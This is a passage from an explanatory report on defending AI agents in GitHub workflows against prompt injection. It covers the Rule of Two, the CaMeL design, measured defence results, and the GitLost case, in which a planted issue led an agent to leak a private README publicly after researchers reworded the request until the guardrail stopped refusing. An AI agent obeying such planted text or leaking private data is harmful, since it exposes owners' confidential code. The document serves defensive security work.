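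1. *Separate reading from acting.* The agent reads the issue with read-only access and records the changes it wants. After it stops, ordinary code checks those requests, and a separate job carries out the ones that pass. According to GitHub's *gh aw*, each of these later jobs has its own limited permissions. The agent never holds the token that can change the project.
2. *Check the output against a fixed list.* The labelling job accepts only labels that already exist and takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event. In Agentic Workflows, the author also chooses which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. This would also limit the harm if an agent decided, without any attacker, to comment on every open issue.
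3. *Use narrow, short-lived credentials and keep them away from the agent.* GitHub keeps the key for the language model in a separate program that passes on the agent's requests. For access to other repositories, GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* prefers the tokens of GitHub Apps to personal ones, because they renew automatically and have finer limits. Daelman also suggests restricting the network addresses from which a token works, so that a thief can't use it elsewhere. Narrow permissions matter more than a short life, since an attack can finish within minutes.
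4. *Load configuration only from the trusted branch.* The workflow can check out the owners' version of the project and give the agent the stranger's changes as text to read. The agent then finds the owners' standing instructions and not the stranger's.
5. *Keep separate caches.* A release job shouldn't load files that a job started by a stranger could have written, which was the fault in Cline's pipeline. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* applies the same idea to an agent's memory by storing it separately for each level of trust.
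6. *Close the exits.* A firewall lets the agent contact only approved destinations. The team also has to count the outputs it allows, such as public comments, because data can leave through them. Permission to push code can be another exit. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* warns that an agent with this permission can alter a workflow that has secrets and unrestricted network access.

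These changes can also keep an agent from doing its job. A labelling agent can work without a compiler, but a coding agent needs the project's tools and scripts. GitHub compromises by letting the agent read the machine's files but not change them, and by hiding selected folders by covering them with empty ones.

GitHub also filters what the agent may read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes ranking text by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Code that maintainers have merged ranks highest, followed by text from the project's members, text from other contributors, and text from people with no history on the project. According to GitHub, agents on public repositories see only text ranked at the member level or higher by default. An agent that sorts issues would then ignore most of the people who report problems, so GitHub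 Next suggests a lower threshold for this job, which still excludes newcomers.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives teams a simple test for deciding what to remove. An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

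An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers attackers who want to change something rather than steal data.

The rule is easy to apply without predicting specific attacks, but the team must give up one of the properties. A mailbox assistant could ignore mail from strangers, work without the user's private documents, or stop sending replies, and many users would object to any of these.

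An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm, for example if it reads strangers' issues and can close any of them. The rule also depends on the team recognising what is sensitive. A reviewer who overlooked the shared build cache might have counted only two of the properties in Cline's triage agent.

The exception for supervised agents is the weakest part of the rule, given how often Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

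### CaMeL

CaMeL is a design that lets one system read untrusted text, use private data and take actions, while strictly controlling how these combine. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a support worker asks the system to answer a customer who wants to know where an order is. It would work as follows:

1. One model sees the worker's request but not the customer's message. It writes a short program: read the message, find the order number, look up the order, and send the customer its status.
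2. A second model reads the message and returns the order number. It has no tools, so instructions in the message can't make it do anything else.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the company's rules. One rule might be that a reply can contain only data about the customer who receives it.

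The customer's message can't add a step because the program exists before any model reads the message. The customer could still give someone else's order number, so the system also needs the check in step 4.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee that its security rules held, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The loss is modest, but the guarantee's value depends on how good the rules are, and someone has to write them for each tool. CaMeL also struggles when the next step depends on what a message says, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. And although the second model can't act on a stranger's instructions, it could still return a misleading summary or overlook a flaw in code.

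### What happened when researchers tested the repairs

Isbarov and colleagues tested several simpler changes on real GitHub workflows. They ran the nine GitInject attacks that arrive through pull requests, and five ordinary review tasks to see how much each change reduced usefulness.

| Change | Ordinary tasks still done | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the GitHub token on the runner | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
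| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Token, tool and Markdown changes together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three, for trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Every project should stop saving the token, since this takes one line and has no drawbacks. This change doesn't protect other credentials, such as the project's Gemini key. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the theft of that key in these tests, but it also kept the agent from doing the one ordinary task that needed a command line.

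The researchers recommend combining the token, tool and Markdown changes for projects that accept outside contributions. Two attacks still worked against all three. One ran up the model bill, and the other used the pull request's description to persuade the reviewer to approve a flaw. In the main experiment, the second attack had worked only on weaker models, so a project that used the three changes with a more resistant model might be vulnerable only to the first.

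A size limit applied before the agent starts would reduce that bill, but a project has to build its own. Running the agent only for trusted authors would prevent the charge altogether. GitHub's *Example* describes how GitHub can skip the run before calling the model. But outside contributors would then get no automatic review.

That last change was certain to score zero because all nine attacks came from people outside the trusted list, whom the filter blocks. The filter would not protect a project that had already merged a malicious configuration file.

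The Markdown change has drawbacks too. It removes `CLAUDE.md` and similar files but also hides legitimate changes to documentation. It doesn't cover the other type of file from which Gemini CLI can load commands, or the custom Python and TypeScript tools that Claude Code Action supports. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could use these. They recommend excluding every file that an agent treats as configuration, though the list of such files keeps growing.

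With only five ordinary tasks, one failure lowers the usefulness score by 20 percentage points, so the measured loss of usefulness from the defences is imprecise. The researchers also reused attacks they had already tried on unprotected workflows, and an attacker who knew about the defences might attack differently.

### GitLost: a leak through a permitted comment

GitLost is a useful test of restructuring because GitHub had built many of these protections into Agentic Workflows. Levi, in *GitLost*, published on 6 July 2026, describes how researchers at the security firm Noma got one of these workflows to publish the contents of a private repository:

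1. The workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue in a public repository. Its agent read the issue and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.
2. The researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. It asked about the README, the introductory file, of a private repository.
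3. An automatic process assigned the issue, which started the agent.
4. The agent fetched the README files from the public repository and the private one, and posted both in a public comment.

GitHub had guardrails against such leaks. The researchers kept varying the wording until one extra word led the model to rephrase its answer instead of refusing. They demonstrated the attack on repositories they controlled, and Levi reports no victims. An outsider could have done the same to any organisation with a similar workflow, without a password or permission to change anything.

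Most of GitHub's other protections could have worked perfectly and made no difference, because the agent didn't need to steal a credential or contact an unfamiliar website. The workflow allowed it to post comments, and a scanner that removes passwords would find none in an ordinary README.

The main fault was the agent's access to private repositories. According to GitHub, the agent can read only the current repository and public ones by default, and someone has to set up extra authentication before it can read other private repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to both an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that "could be talked around". GitHub warns in its documentation that one of its main layers of protection doesn't guard against wrongly assigned permissions.

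That is a fair reading, but GitHub also knowingly left a gap. In its undated post on filtering, GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The system tracked private data but did not yet stop it from reaching a public place. Willison had already described, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, how researchers used a public issue to get private information from an agent connected to GitHub.

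GitHub Next explains the missing control with a rule from information flow control, an established security method. The agent has a set of tags for the private sources it may read, and each destination has a set of tags for the private data it may receive. The agent may write to a destination only if:

agent's tags ⊆ destination's tags

The symbol ⊆ means that every tag in the first set is also in the second. An agent with access to a private repository called *payroll* has the set {payroll}. A public comment has the empty set, {}. Since {payroll} is not contained in {}, the software blocks the comment, even if someone requests it in an issue. The rule would also block harmless comments from the same agent, so a team would need to use an agent without access to private repositories to answer strangers.

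### GitHub's response and the remedy

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site.

On 12 July, six days after Noma's post, GitHub merged *feat* (2026), a code change that refers to default protections against moving private data to public places and adds a setting for switching them off. Maintainers can't switch them all off in strict mode, the product's default security setting. The change doesn't mention GitLost, and GitHub had already written the protections into a technical specification, so it may have planned the work before Noma published. The setting is still a sensible way to handle exceptions, because a maintainer who needs to move data this way has to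 ask for it explicitly.

Teams can avoid relying on these protections by giving an agent that answers public issues access only to its own repository. This limit would have stopped GitLost even after the model had followed the request. If staff need answers drawn from private repositories, a separate workflow can post them where only staff can read them.

Noma also advises organisations to sanitise user input before an agent reads it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Sanitising seems less useful because the hostile issue read like an ordinary business request. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi emphasises isolation, staged review and narrow credentials more than filtering the text.

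### Keeping the step deterministic

A script can't follow a stranger's instructions written in ordinary English. If no model runs when a request arrives, that request can't cause prompt injection. The company can still use AI to build the script:

1. A model drafts rules from past requests.
2. A programmer reads the rules and tests them on old requests with known answers.
3. The script handles new requests without a model.
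4. When the script stops or makes too many mistakes, a model suggests a repair, which goes through the same review and testing.

In the labelling example, the keyword rule missed "you charged me twice". A model could suggest adding phrases about double charges to the billing rule. The company would get some of the agent's better labelling while keeping a program that can only add labels. It would also avoid paying for a model on every request, and its tests would remain useful until the script or the requests changed. In the comparison of a robot and an agent fetching medical reports, the robot was cheaper and more accurate.

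Some risk remains. The model may read hostile requests while it drafts or repairs the rules, and they could lead it to add a harmful command. The model should therefore work without live credentials, and a programmer should read every change. But an outsider's text would reach a model only during these repairs, perhaps once a month, so an attacker would have far fewer chances to succeed. The script can also contain ordinary bugs, including script injection.

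### How much autonomy does the task need?

Ali and colleagues argue that a company should choose the design with the "minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome". A simple script that gets half the labels wrong isn't reliable enough, but there are options between a script and an agent with a full set of tools.

| Design | A suitable task | What a deceived model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Compare an invoice's amount with its order | Nothing, because no model runs |
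| Model that picks from a fixed list | Label a request written in ordinary English | Pick the wrong item |
| Model that drafts text for a person | Summarise a long complaint | Mislead the reader |
| Agent with tools | Find out why a software build failed | Anything its tools and permissions allow |

*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar idea as a process diagram that software can run. The diagram fixes the order of the steps and the conditions for each branch. Ordinary code or people carry out most steps, and agents handle only those that need flexible reasoning, such as analysing a request. Three of the paper's four authors work for the company that makes the software.

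An agent's answer can be wrong even when the workflow diagram is fixed. In this design, the agent writes its results into a shared record that later branches can depend on, which allows a Prompt-to-Script flow. A payment step that follows an agent therefore still needs its own check against the order.

A script is unsuitable when nobody can write down the rules in advance. It can't reliably summarise an unfamiliar complaint, answer an open question or judge whether new code is safe. It also can't investigate a problem when each finding determines where to look next. Other tasks could have a script but come up too rarely to justify writing one.

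Tasks that need an agent with all three properties in the Rule of Two are the hardest to make safe. One example is investigating a customer's complaint across internal systems and replying automatically. The company could instead have the agent write its findings in an internal note without links or images, then have a member of staff check them and write the reply. This saves less time than full automation, but the agent can no longer send private records directly to the customer.
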